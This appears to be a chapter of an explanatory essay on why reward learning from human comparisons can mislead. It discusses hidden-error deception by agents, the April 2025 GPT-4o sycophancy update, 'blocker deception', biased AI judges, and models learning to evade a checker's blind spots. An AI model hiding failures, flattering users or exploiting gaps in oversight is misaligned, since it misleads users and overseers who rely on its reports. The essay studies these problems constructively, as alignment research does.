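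### Raters who see only part of the work

Chat models increasingly carry out tasks such as installing software, and a rater may see only a summary or a log. Lang and colleagues study this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one example, an agent can add a command that discards error messages, so the rater has to guess what an empty log means.

Suppose an installation is worth 3 to the user if it works and −5 if it fails, and it works half the time. A successful installation always appears in the log. The rater thinks that one in ten empty logs hides a failure and that the agent did nothing in the other nine, so he values an empty log at −0.5.

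| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries, and leaves any error in the log | −1 | −1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −1 | 1.25 |

Training on the rater's verdicts favours the agent that hides its errors, although the user would be better off if that agent did nothing. Making the rater more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because if he assumed that every empty log concealed a failure, he would give −5 to an agent that had sensibly done nothing. Agents might then go to unnecessary trouble to look good. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They also prove that comparisons can leave the true reward uncertain even if the developer knows exactly what the rater saw and how he interpreted it.

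OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". If a model does conceal an obstacle that stopped its work, preference training could be the cause, for the reason Lang and colleagues give. Automatic rewards for finishing tasks could have the same effect, and so could a change in how the model summarises its work. Researchers could test Lang and colleagues' explanation directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with graders who see only the final report and one with graders who see everything the model did.

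### Raters who want different things

Even attentive, well-informed raters disagree. Suppose 70 percent of them slightly prefer a recipe without an allergy warning because it is shorter, while the other 30 percent have allergies and strongly prefer the warning. If leaving out the warning is worth 1 to each person in the first group and −10 to each in the second, its average value is −2.3. But each rater's choice counts equally, however strong the preference, so the reward model scores the recipe without the warning 0.85 higher.

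*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2024) shows that when raters differ in ways the developer doesn't record, a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each answer beats the alternatives. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B. But A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, while B wins 70 percent, since it beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time. The reward model therefore ranks B first. No rater ranks C first, yet if the developer had left C out, the reward model would have ranked A first.

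Developers can model disagreement between raters instead of only averaging their judgements. When raters split over two answers, a standard reward model scores the answers closer together, as if raters thought them similarly good. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) estimates both the average value people place on an answer and how widely their valuations spread around that average. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that it is enough to also know what share of people would put each answer above a low standard and what share would put it above a high one.

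These standards could be "acceptable" and "good", with values of 0 and 1. If 84 percent of people find an answer acceptable and 50 percent find it good, a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fits both figures. If 69 percent find another answer acceptable and 50 percent find it good, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. A developer who wanted to avoid answers that many people find unacceptable would choose the first. In their experiments, the researchers took the extra labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the gains they report don't show that human raters would apply the two standards consistently. Van Praag and Baarsma had the same difficulty with steps on the life satisfaction ladder.

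One rater can also be torn between two values, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. If he can't choose between two options, developers usually discard the comparison. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose letting him say that the options are incomparable, which is different from saying they are equally good. This would show the developer where values conflict, but it makes the reward harder to fit, and the developer has to know in advance how many objectives there are.

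### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the new version was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

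The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, more recent data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report testing each change's contribution, so the episode is evidence that these ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't prove that they caused it here.

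A useful signal can do harm once it has enough weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs-up signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If thumbs-up data make up 10 percent of the reward, the candid answer scores 0.22 higher overall. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive results from users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user just told that her business plan is brilliant may well press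 the thumbs-up, and she is unlikely to change her vote if the plan fails a year later.

### Values from text and written principles

Chat models also learn about values from the vast amount of text they are trained on before anyone compares two answers. In that text, people explain what they care about, complain when others ignore it and argue about what to do when values conflict. The woman in Ohio can't reveal her concern for the Alaskan coast by what she buys, but she can write to a newspaper about it, and many people did write about the spill. Few demonstrations would teach a household robot that people hate to see their vases broken, but a language model's training text describes this many times. A value that barely shows up in comparisons can therefore still be well documented in the training text.

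Developers also write principles down. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers against a list of principles, and its judgements replace human judgements of harmfulness. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, the company first trains models on examples of ideal answers, then rewards answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on "alignment values training" and tests of whether the model misleads users about its coding work or a broken search tool.

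Sharma and colleagues provide evidence that such knowledge can make up for some of what comparisons miss. They used the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023, to pick the best of many candidate answers. When they added text before each candidate showing the user explicitly asking for the truth, the same reward model picked more truthful answers. It could evidently already recognise many of the falsehoods, but training on comparisons had not taught it to penalise them enough.

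That result also suggests a limit to the counter-argument, since knowing that people value honesty doesn't make a model honest unless the reward reflects it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but none of the company's release tests measured it. In text, people also tend to say what matters without saying how much. A set of principles may call for both honesty and kindness, but a model still has to decide what to tell a grieving man who asks whether his poem for the funeral is any good. Comparisons can show how people make that trade-off, although inattentive raters will underestimate whichever value is harder to see. Published text also overrepresents people who write a lot, much as rents reflect the preferences of people who can afford to bid.

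Developers increasingly use another language model to apply the principles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when such a judge overemphasises attractive values. They searched for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model using a judge instructed either to emphasise or to suppress each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. This effect is modest for values chosen to encourage sycophancy, and values picked at random changed the results in both directions. Written principles can therefore introduce the same bias as human raters, but a developer can inspect and revise a principle more easily than the habits of a thousand raters.

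In the same study, adding a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average across 14 models. Some of this agreement therefore comes from the information a model is given when it answers, and better comparisons wouldn't necessarily remove it.

### Better questions, checking tools and later feedback

Developers can also improve the comparisons themselves, for example by choosing pairs of answers that differ in something they want to learn about, as Mas and Pallais did with job offers. Movva and colleagues' method can show whether a set of answers varies in the right ways before anyone pays to have them compared. Researchers can also turn existing comparisons into a list of written principles and look for any they would reject. Findeis et al. (2025) do this with a language model in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, although Movva and colleagues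 report that this method missed the harmful preferences they found in Chatbot Arena.

Once developers find a preference they don't want, they can correct the data. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes that had favoured unsafe content over a refusal, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent on a safety test where guessing would score 25 percent, with no clear loss on other tasks. The improvement came from the researchers' own judgement about which answers were unsafe. A small amount of outside guidance can therefore outweigh a bias in the votes, but it doesn't help with values that nobody has thought to look for.

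Asking raters directly about accuracy is not enough, because they also need a way to check the facts. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers about specific errors, but an assertive tone still misled the workers. The workers also marked answers to a different question as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge factuality separately. Hosking and colleagues suggest that a bad first impression affected the workers' other judgements.

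Computers can check some answers, such as code or arithmetic, without a rater. For other answers, a model can look for mistakes and show them to the rater. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false alarms. In Xing's terms, a tool like this helps if it raises attention to differences that raters would otherwise miss.

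Training can also exploit whatever the tool overlooks. Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of a model's errors, and the developer subtracts 1 from an answer's score when the checker finds an error in it. A confident but wrong answer that scored 0.3 more than the accurate one now scores 0.7 less if the checker catches the error, but still scores 0.3 more if it doesn't. After training, the model will make far fewer of the errors the checker catches and keep making the ones it misses, so the checker may catch hardly any of the errors that remain.

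Collecting feedback after the outcome addresses a different problem, which is that an answer's tone can sway users before they know whether it worked. A user who asked for tax advice, for example, could rate the answer once the tax office has replied. *RLHS* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested a faster version, in which evaluators see a simulation of what would happen next before they rate the answer. In simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, the resulting models served users better than those trained with ordinary RLHF. However, the simulation has to include the relevant consequence, and real outcomes can take a long time to arrive. A young worker who follows bad pension advice may not find out for forty years. Good advice also sometimes turns out badly by chance, so a developer would need many outcomes to tell it from bad advice.
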